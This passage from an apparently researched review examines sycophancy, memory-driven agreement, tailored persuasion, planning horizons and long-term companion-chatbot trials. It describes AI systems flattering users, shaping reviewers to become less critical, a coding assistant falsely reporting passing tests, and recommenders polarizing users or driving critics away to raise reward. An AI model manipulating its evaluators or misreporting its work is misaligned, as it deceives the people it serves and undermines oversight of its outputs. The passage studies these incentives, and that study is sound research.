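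The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. The explanations came closer to a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views accurately. By contrast, flattering people about a personal conflict apparently did not require an accurate picture of them.

### Memory as a source of agreement

Chatbots increasingly store facts about users and add them to later conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the sycophancy this can cause from ordinary sycophancy, in which a chatbot adjusts its answer to an opinion in the user's current message. With memory, a user can ask a neutral question and receive an answer adjusted to something they said weeks earlier. When the researchers placed a mistaken memory before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Its rate of sycophantic answers rose from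 24.3% to 52.3%, the largest increase among the three models tested.

The way a system stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models given the earlier conversations directly, and that much of the increase came from extracting the memories. This may be because a summary can keep a user's mistaken belief but drop the discussion that corrected it.

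*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting users' factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Hu and colleagues conclude that more elaborate memory systems tend to overuse personal information more. Their overall scores support this, but the pattern is less consistent for agreement with factual errors, where GPT-4o mini did about as badly with simple retrieval of past conversations as with the more elaborate systems.

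*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming result, a median failure rate of about 97% for memory-induced sycophancy across 18 models. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of cases. But *PersistBench* searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. It also counted a case as a failure if any of three replies was sycophantic. If every reply had the same independent chance of failing, a 59% failure rate would mean that about 26% of replies were sycophantic, and 97% would mean about 69%.

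Pulipaka and colleagues argue that these cases approximate the risk in actual use. The search makes that doubtful, but it does not undermine comparisons between models. Failures became much less common when the researchers turned memory off, so the stored information caused many of them.

Removing memories can also remove useful personalization. When Pulipaka and colleagues added only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Instructions to distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones, and not to treat opinions as facts, balanced these two kinds of failure better. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing filters that limit what agents store and tracking how much useful personalization remains.

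Training and product design seem to affect how much a model agrees with users more than its capability does. On PersistBench, Gemini 3 Pro failed every sycophancy case while GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, and larger versions of two open models did about as badly as smaller ones.

None of these benchmarks measured whether tailored agreement changes how people judge other answers. To find out, researchers could give reviewers drafts tailored to their own profile or to someone else's, then have everyone rate the same generic drafts.

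### Learning from one person and from many

A system could also do without a profile and learn what pleases a person from their ratings. This is slow. Suppose a user approves 60% of answers in a warm style and 50% of answers in a plain one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there were none, a developer would need this many conversations with each style:

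n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The numerator's second factor measures how much yes-or-no ratings vary by chance. Comparing the two styles requires 770 rated conversations in total.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid participants in an eight-week field experiment to have at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). At ten conversations a week, a user who rated every one would take about a year and a half to give 770 ratings. The students in Jain and colleagues' experiment sent about 45 queries a week, so they would take 17 weeks if they rated every answer. If they rated only one answer in a hundred, they would take about 33 years, and their tastes would probably have changed by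 then.

A developer could choose between the styles with less certainty than that. After 50 conversations with each style, the one this user prefers would have the higher approval rate about 84% of the time, so choosing the leader would usually be right. Larger differences take fewer conversations to detect, and 36 with each style are enough to tell 80% approval from 50%. Written comments could speed up learning further, because a comment such as "too many caveats" gives a system more information than a thumbs-down. Learning from one person's ratings is therefore feasible for strong preferences but slow for weak ones.

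Pooling ratings across users removes most of this limit. If 770 users share a trait that predicts a preference for warm answers, each needs to rate only one conversation. A new user with the same trait can then get warm answers immediately. This is only weak evidence of a change in kind, because the new user resembles the people who supplied the ratings. Pooling also can't reveal a preference that no recorded trait predicts.

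A model may not need further ratings to agree with a user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, user profiles changed the model's answers immediately, without any training on those users' feedback.

More data seems to help less for arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a personalized reward model on data from many participants, yet personalization still added less than a point. Salvi and colleagues point out that tailoring can work only if people respond differently to the same message, which some earlier researchers dispute. The system must also be able to predict those differences.

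The benefit of tailoring arguments shrinks quickly when a system often chooses the wrong one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one argument moves half of all people by 12 points and the rest by 8, and another does the reverse. Either one moves people by 10 points on average. Perfect tailoring would raise this to 12, but a system that chose the better argument for only 60% of people would reach 10.4. Pooled data could help the system choose better, but the gain over using one argument for everyone could not exceed 2 points.

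### What cheap tailoring adds

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* that, until recently, the cost of profiling people and writing to each of them limited personalization. A human writer who took ten minutes to tailor each message would need about 83 years of full-time work to write a million. A campaign would instead write for a few large groups, much like the 24 groups in the donation experiments. Caffier and colleagues observe that language models can tailor a message to each recipient at virtually no cost.

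The low cost of automated tailoring makes very small benefits worth pursuing. If tailoring changed one decision in a thousand, no campaign would pay a writer to do it, but an automated system that reached ten million people would change 10,000 decisions. Low cost also makes it practical to tailor messages to groups too small for human writers to address. And it lets a developer try many kinds of tailoring on live users, which provides the variety needed to select those that raise approval.

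However, a lower cost does not make each message more effective. If tailoring adds an average of 0.43 points per reader, it adds the same average across a million readers. Selection on pooled ratings might improve the tailoring through better predictions, but each reader would still have the same attention and the same reasons to resist.

Opportunities to persuade are also limited, as the field experiment by Velez and colleagues illustrates. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot with the usual consumer features, and asked those who already used AI to bring over a summary of their preferences. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

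The main obstacle was that the topic rarely came up. Forty percent of the participants never had a conversation that mentioned it, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics. If the chatbot had no effect on those 40%, its average effect on the others was about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief, covert remarks therefore had little effect even on the people who received them. The experiment did not compare personalized and generic versions of the chatbot, so it shows the limits of covert persuasion rather than of personalization.

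A chatbot has more opportunities to tailor its agreement to a user than to persuade them about a particular topic. It can try to win approval by agreeing with whatever the user brings up, without having to steer the conversation toward a topic such as universal basic income. If a reviewer rates 20 drafts a day, a system has 20 chances a day to fit their known preferences.

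## Longer planning horizons

A system that fits each draft to a reviewer's known preferences wins approval immediately, but other kinds of influence take longer to work. Suppose an assistant defends every omission in its drafts. The reviewer finds this irritating for a week, then stops asking for the missing details and approves nearly everything for the next six months. Training would discourage this behavior if it counted only the next rating, but could encourage it if it counted six months of ratings.

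### Three kinds of horizon

The word "horizon" can refer to three spans of time. The optimization horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards. The planning horizon is how far ahead a trained model looks when it chooses what to do. The selection horizon is how long developers watch a version of a system before deciding whether to keep it. They often decide with an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results.

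A system can have a long horizon of one kind and a short one of another. In MindGames, o3 had to plan which facts to disclose over a whole conversation, although it had no earlier feedback from its targets. By contrast, a simple program can learn from long-run rewards without looking ahead, by storing an estimate of each action's long-run value and picking the action with the highest estimate. A developer combines a short optimization horizon with a long selection horizon by training a chatbot on ratings of single answers but keeping whichever version retains the most users after a month.

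An agent that can plan further ahead could plan how to win its evaluators' approval if training or selection has rewarded approval over a long period. The ability does not in itself lead an agent to influence its evaluators. An agent that can plan a week of programming may use that ability only to order its tasks.

### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with one for each state of mind a person might be in. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

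- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states," each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that an action leads to a particular next state of both the world and the person.
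- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward that the person would give for that step when in cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore raise later rewards either by improving the world or by changing the person who judges it. In this framework, a system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is close to that of evaluator shaping, except that θ also includes passing moods and mistaken beliefs.

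If the person judges each step as they are at that moment, a system that maximizes total reward over H steps is maximizing the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do roughly this when they use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time. In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first exposure earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values every later exposure at +100. Doing nothing earns 10 a step from the original Bob. Over H steps, constant influence therefore earns

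−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

and doing nothing earns 10H. After two steps, influence has only broken even, while doing nothing has earned 20. After three steps, influence has earned 100 and doing nothing 30. The best policy leaves Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and converts him if it is three or more.

These numbers alone do not determine whether the influence is harmful. The paper uses the same numbers for an example of an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, dislikes being nudged to exercise when she is tired but welcomes it once she is energized. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, although the two problems are mathematically identical. A longer horizon can favor teaching and coaching for the same reason it can favor manipulation.

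### Unreliable influence and a general theorem

Bob's conversion is certain, but real attempts to influence people often fail. Suppose the first exposure converts Bob only with probability q, and the recommender stops trying if it fails. Trying once is better than doing nothing when

−100 + (H − 1)[100q + 10(1 − q)] > 10H

which simplifies to H > 1 + 11/(9q). (If doing nothing earned 0 instead of 10, the condition would be H > 1 + 1/q.)

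| Chance that influence works | Shortest horizon at which it pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 steps |
| 50% | 4 steps |
| 10% | 14 steps |
| 1% | 124 steps |

If attempts to influence people sometimes fail, the recommender needs a longer planning horizon for an attempt to be worthwhile, but it still has an incentive to try. Letting it try again after a failure would not shorten the horizons needed, because at the shortest one, too little time would remain for a second attempt to make up for what it loses.

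Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 1. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and a person with exactly two possible reward functions. The system must be able to reach a state in which an influence action permanently switches the person from the first function to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the switch than any policy earns without it, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will influence the person. Any reward lost in bringing about the switch is lost only once, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his original state whenever the recommender does nothing.

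The theorem applies however small the second state's advantage is. Suppose a reviewer would approve 60% of an assistant's drafts, or 61% after losing interest in footnotes, and the assistant would lose five approvals by bringing about this change. The extra approvals would make up for that loss after 500 drafts, or 25 working days for a reviewer who sees 20 a day. But the theorem describes the best possible policy, and training may never produce it.

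### What a longer horizon adds and removes

In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a longer optimization horizon makes more strategies available, since a system that trains on five-step episodes cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps. It also gives the system more time to make up for any reward it gives up while influencing people.

Training that selects only for immediate approval works against any strategy that lowers approval at first. Suppose evaluators approve 50% of plain answers but only 40% of answers that defend an omission. Each round of selection then multiplies the odds of defending omissions by 0.8, so a strategy that starts at 10% of answers falls below 1% after 11 rounds, even if it would have raised approval later. A longer planning horizon is therefore more likely to add a new kind of influence than easier tailoring, which mostly extends what selection already does. However,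 many ways of influencing evaluators don't lower approval at first. Warm answers that gradually make plain ones seem cold, for example, win approval from the start, so training can favor them even if the AI plans no further than the current answer.

A longer horizon can also make a system safer, because it includes more of the long-term costs of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts more clicks than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned. In a made-up version, a trusting reader gives clickbait a reward of 10 and news a reward of 6. After one piece of clickbait, the reader permanently loses trust and gives news a reward of only 2. A recommender that counts only the next reward shows clickbait. Over five steps, however, showing clickbait once and then news earns 10 + 4 × 2 = 18, while showing only news earns 5 × 6 = 30.

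The best five-step policy, with a total of 34, is to show news four times and then clickbait once, because the loss from clickbait would come after the fifth step. A recommender that makes a new five-step plan after every article never reaches that last step, so it keeps showing news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could be long enough for a recommender to learn how to addict its users.

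A coding assistant that falsely reports passing tests is in a similar position to the clickbait recommender. The user approves of its work today but will disapprove next week if the program crashes and they trace the crash to the assistant. A longer horizon discourages the false report only if the user makes that connection.

No general rule identifies the safest planning horizon. In one of the paper's examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1 step, possible but not worthwhile at 2 to 5 steps, the best policy at 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again at 16 or more. In another, the best policy alternates between influence and inaction with each added step, however long the horizon becomes.

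### Which version of the person judges

With real-time reward, Bob judges each step by the standards he holds at the time. Developers could instead collect one judgment at the end, or keep using the standards he had at the beginning. This choice affects the AI's incentive to influence Bob as much as its planning horizon does.

| Horizon (steps) | Doing nothing | Influence, judged at each step | Influence, judged by Bob at the end | Influence, judged by the original Bob |
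|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

If a person judges an AI only at the end, the AI benefits from influencing them even if it plans only one step ahead, because the score leaves out any objections they would have had before being influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF can resemble this case. A rater reads a whole answer before scoring it, so if each word counts as a step, the earlier words can change the rater before they give the score. If each turn of a conversation counts as a step, the same training looks myopic. A rating at the end of a long conversation, or of an agent's project that took several days, leaves more room for such changes.

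Using Bob's original standards removes the incentive to convert him. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), by Kasirzadeh and Evans, considers a similar remedy, which is to model a user's initial preferences and reward the recommender according to that model. They object that this would serve users badly when their interests changed independently of the recommender, for example if a user became interested in politics.

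Carroll and colleagues also note that if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one and to bring him back if he changes his mind. Fixed standards can also reward changing a person. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though this loses 10 points a step by the standards he then has.

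The paper compares eight possible objectives. Each one either rewards some influence that people might object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Long horizons from outside the training objective

Even when training is myopic, other parts of the development process may favor long-term influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as when a recommender changes what its users like or which people use it. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

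In their test, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect at each step of a game. Defecting adds half a point to the present reward but takes a full point off the next one. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per step, while always cooperating averages 0. A myopic agent should defect, and with ordinary myopic training the agents almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many agents in large populations then learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own training still counted only the present reward. Agents that cooperated earlier in an interval tended to have higher rewards at its end, so they were more likely to be copied.

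Agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. The same correlation affected a myopic learner with no outer loop, which kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A reward that covers only the present step therefore does not guarantee myopic behavior.

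The choice of metric can also lengthen the horizon. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but its predictions included the effects of later videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. A chatbot that chose each answer by predicting whether the user would return next week would have a horizon of at least a week, even if it never planned beyond one answer.

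Long A/B tests resemble the outer loop in population-based training. If one version of an assistant makes its users less critical, it receives higher ratings from them for the rest of the test. But long tests allow few rounds of selection. A company that ran one month-long test at a time and kept the better of two versions would make 12 choices a year, enough to pick one version out of 4,096. This can favor long-term strategies that some versions already use, but it finds rare ones slowly. Companies that run many tests in parallel can search faster.

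Krueger and colleagues tested a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in their game, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. An equivalent A/B test would reassign users to a different version every day. That would weaken selection for long-term manipulation, but it would also hide long-term benefits and harms.

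### Simulated recommenders

Most experiments on long horizons use simulated people. Krueger and colleagues built a simple news recommender in which showing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see use the service more. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type.

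At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive. The result is direct evidence that capability matters, though it comes from a simulation. Context swapping did not work well in this setting.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with different planning horizons. Reinforcement learning on long-term engagement pushed the preferences of a simulated group of users toward a single point, and myopic training had a weaker effect in the same direction. Under random recommendations, which the researchers used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite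 direction.

The researchers scored each recommender by how engaging its choices would have been to users whose preferences had changed only in ways considered safe. The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one. The myopic one scored 40% worse than a recommender that the researchers had penalized for shifting preferences, though that recommender had an advantage because it was trained toward this kind of score. The method penalizes any unusual shift in preferences, so it would also penalize a recommender that taught its users something. The researchers simulated the users with an existing mathematical model of how preferences change, so the percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real people.

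The clearest example of an initial sacrifice comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their recommender made 30 suggestions to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action.

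With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles they were unlikely to click. It then returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It learned to exploit polarization with all the users except the centrist, probably because a centrist had no opposing side in this simulation.

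A rough calculation shows why this strategy increased total clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 expected clicks, so a recommender that counted only the next click would not do it. But if this raises the chance of a click on left-wing articles from 40% to the 75% limit, each later left-wing suggestion gains 0.35 expected clicks, and the recommender recovers the loss after seven suggestions.

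Kasirzadeh and Evans built the backlash into the simulation, citing evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarize social media users. Their result shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often one exists with real people. Under their proposed test, a recommender exploits this kind of influence if its suggestions differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where suggestions didn't affect users' preferences. Researchers can run that comparison in a simulation, but with real users they would have to estimate the result.

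### What developers reward now

Some recommenders are already trained to increase long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, does this. The researchers looked for behavior within a session that predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones. They did not reward retention directly because return visits are infrequent, come late and are hard to attribute to any one recommendation. About 4% of occasional users became regular ones. Given one user who did and one who did not, the best model rated the first as more likely to do so 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

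Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Clicking on many things briefly looked like a good sign until the researchers accounted for how much each user had seen, and then became a bad one. They used these findings to design three rewards and tested them on the home feed with 1.5% of traffic for about a month:

- Rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the same session raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%.
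- Penalizing images that users opened and quickly abandoned raised such sessions by 0.16% and total time spent by 0.35%.
- Giving extra weight to images that users engaged with outside their established interests raised such sessions by 0.1%. The share of weekly users who pursued two or more interests rose by 0.18%.

These gains are small, but large companies make many such changes. The reward for new interests deliberately favors recommendations that broaden what people use the service for. It may have changed what users like or only revealed interests they already had, and the experiment could not show which.

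Most of the rewards extend only to the end of a session. Developers consider retention when they choose which behavior to reward and which version to keep, so the longest horizon is in this outer loop. The first penalty for abandoned images counted any image closed within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for these users corrected the problem.

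Developers train chatbots mainly on short-term signals. In *Position*, a paper on training language models for users' well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that raters usually compare answers within a single session, while developers rarely measure what happens to users afterward. In the chatbot experiments by Han and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, rewards likewise came from reactions to messages or short conversations. Retention targets and usage-based pricing still affect which products companies build.

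Anderson and colleagues regard the short horizon as a cause of sycophancy and want companies to offer an optional mode that rewards later outcomes, such as less regret or sustained progress toward a goal. Their reasoning resembles the argument for avoiding clickbait, since a user may enjoy being told today that a plan is good but regret following it a month later.

However, the system may also have changed the person who reports the regret. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If training maximizes her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to change her diet. Alice ends up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start. In a survey six months later, she would report no regret. It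 would be harder for the assistant to improve a result that does not depend on her opinion, such as her blood pressure, by changing her mind.

### Noise, credit and people who leave

Long-term outcomes provide much less information than ratings of single answers. Suppose a new style of answer raises the share of users still active after a month from 50% to 50.5%. By the calculation used for the warm and plain styles, a developer would need about 157,000 users for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would take a month and compare only two options. A large service can run such a test, but it could collect far more ratings of single answers in the same time.

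It is harder still to attribute the outcome to particular answers. If a reviewer who sees 20 drafts a day has become less critical after 100 working days, developers can't tell from that result which of the 2,000 drafts were responsible. They can reward early signs that predict later approval, as Pinterest did, but a sign may predict an outcome without causing it. For example, people who save many images on Pinterest may return often simply because they like the service.

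A longer horizon can nevertheless make a lasting change easier to detect. Suppose an intervention permanently raises reviewers' average approval rate from 60% to 61%. With one later rating from each reviewer, a developer would need about 37,500 reviewers in each group to detect the increase. With 100 later ratings from each, about 3,900 per group would be enough if reviewers' usual approval rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even a thousand ratings each would reduce the number only to about 3,600, because most of the remaining noise would come from differences between reviewers. These figures assume the intervention is already known, whereas a training process would have to find it first.

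People also leave, which shortens the horizon in practice. In the example of the reviewer who lost interest in footnotes, the assistant gave up five approvals and needed 500 drafts to regain them. If the reviewer had a 1% chance of leaving after each draft, the assistant could expect only 99 more drafts and a total gain of about one approval, which would not make up for the five it lost. Many training methods have a similar effect because they give less weight to later rewards. Theorem 1 does not account for this discounting, so it overstates the incentive to influence people when the benefit is small and slow to arrive.

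When evaluators leave, it can also look as if standards have changed. Suppose 500 evaluators approve 80% of a system's outputs and another 500 approve 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the stricter group leaves, the average rises to about 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can detect this by following the same people over time. Whether training encourages a system to drive critics away depends on what the developer rewards. If every evaluator rates one output a day, the departures raise the average approval rate but reduce total approvals from 600 to 500 a day, so training on the average would encourage driving critics away, while training on the total would discourage it.

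## Repeated use by the same person

Repeated use gives an assistant many more chances to influence someone than a single conversation does. A reviewer may come to trust an assistant that is usually right, grow fond of it, and get into the habit of asking it first. They then compare its answers with other people's less often. After six months they might approve its summaries without opening the reports they summarize, even though no single conversation persuaded them to stop checking.

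### Interaction time as a limit on persuasion

In the essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion is limited by how little time persuaders spend interacting with each person. Canvassing and propaganda seemed to have small effects, but people often encounter them for only minutes a week. A friend or spouse probably has far more influence because they spend more time with the person. An AI system that talked with someone every day could change that person's opinions a great deal, even if it argued no better than a human.

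Barnes described two systems that would remove this limit. The first is a companion with an even chance of forming an emotional bond with a given person after some months. If a bond formed, the companion would influence that person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant that earns trust by being right about everyday matters the user can check. The user then relies on it for questions they can't check and lets it filter their news.

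Neither system would have to plan far ahead. The conversations last minutes or hours, skilled people provide examples to imitate, and developers can ask participants for their opinions right afterward. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute training conversations. No single conversation would need to have a lasting effect, as long as people trusted the system and came back before the effect wore off.

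A rough calculation shows how much repeated use could matter. In the political experiments with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month, which is roughly what would remain if a fifth faded each week. If a weekly conversation moved someone by 1 point and the total shift faded at that rate, it would reach 4.2 points after eight weeks and level off at 5. With daily conversations, it would level off at about 32 points, though it would take just as long to approach that limit. This assumes that each conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely when people hear the same arguments again.

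### The forecasts five years later

Barnes gave the companion and the assistant a 30% chance each of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 15% chance to a much stronger persuader, which could become a wary stranger's most trusted source. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up," and their accuracy is hard to judge. The essay's descriptions of life five years later are easier to check, since those five years have now passed.

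In the pessimistic sketch, almost all teenagers try romantic chatbots and 30% of young single people use one regularly. In the optimistic sketch, perhaps 5% of the population use them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. These figures are closer to the optimistic sketch, although the survey covered all adults and asked about more than romance. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that as many as 70% of US teenagers have used AI companions, which is closer to the pessimistic sketch.

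The essay's central sketch was more accurate about assistants. It predicted that developers would improve them largely through user feedback, and that the assistants would learn to give good arguments for what users already believed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had much the same problem. Barnes expected companions to be separate products with realistic avatars, but 68% of the people in the UK survey who used AI for company used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

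Brief conversations can change opinions more than Barnes expected. In the essay, Barnes reasoned that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short interactions with someone they have no reason to trust, but later experiments changed political opinions by about 10 points in nine minutes. The time spent talking may still limit how long the change lasts.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

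In their trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its hidden states. By multiplying the vector by different numbers, they made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from a cold and formal one at −1 to one at +1 that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life.

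The 2,028 adults talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later for a final survey.

| Measure (0–100 scale) | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change in the difference |
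| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | No significant effect after one conversation |

Participants gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Yet those with warm versions ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something without liking it. About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but feel sadder about parting from it. The researchers estimate that warm versions caused this pattern in one additional person for every 23 who used them.

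Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The increase may therefore reflect the end of the trial as much as a steadily growing bond. Participants also talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether those who wanted to talk to it more would have done so.

These results are partly reassuring for a developer who trains on ratings. Ratings from a first conversation would exaggerate how much more engaging people find a warm chatbot, but later ratings would correct most of the error. At the rate measured, the warm chatbot's lead would disappear after about 31 conversations. A developer who rewarded return visits might not get this correction, because people's wish for contact did not fade as their enjoyment did.

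Engagement, attachment and the wish for companionship all peaked with the moderately warm version, at +0.5, while the warmest version put people off. Training on these ratings would therefore lead to moderate warmth, and could do so without any understanding of why people prefer it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

After a month, people who used warm versions of the chatbot were more inclined, by 4.9 points, to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. A single conversation had no significant effect on this belief. Repeated use of one system can apparently change how people think about other systems, although a belief about consciousness is not a standard for judging answers.

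*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar change in whom people want to talk to. After 28 days of using AI, participants assigned to discuss personal matters with it had about three times the odds of preferring AI for such conversations as those assigned to other topics. If 10% of the second group preferred AI, about 25% of the first would. For participants who could talk about anything, the odds were 2.25 times as high. Because the researchers assigned the topics, the shift can't be explained only by lonely people choosing personal conversations.

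### Three weeks of agreement

Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions about tone the same and varied how much GPT-4o agreed with its users. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or to a control group without AI. Each participant in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal situations, most of which involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

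Participants usually preferred friends and family to the AI for advice. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points smaller among those who used the sycophantic version than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. They did not become measurably less humble about their opinions.

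Repeated use seems to have maintained these effects more than it increased them, except that participants felt the AI understood them better as the three weeks went on. This feeling grew with both the sycophantic and neutral versions, and faster with the sycophantic one, although neither remembered earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the same feeling declined. People may tire of a chatbot that acts like a friend sooner than of one that takes their side, but the trials also differed in topics, schedules and models.

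*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a three-week sycophancy trial in which participants with a sycophantic AI increasingly asked it subjective questions about their lives. Participants with a balanced AI showed no statistically significant increase. But a direct comparison of the trends found no difference between the groups, so the increase may have had nothing to do with sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that within five days, personalized models changed how 992 people sought advice and shared information, so some effects of regular use may build up quickly.

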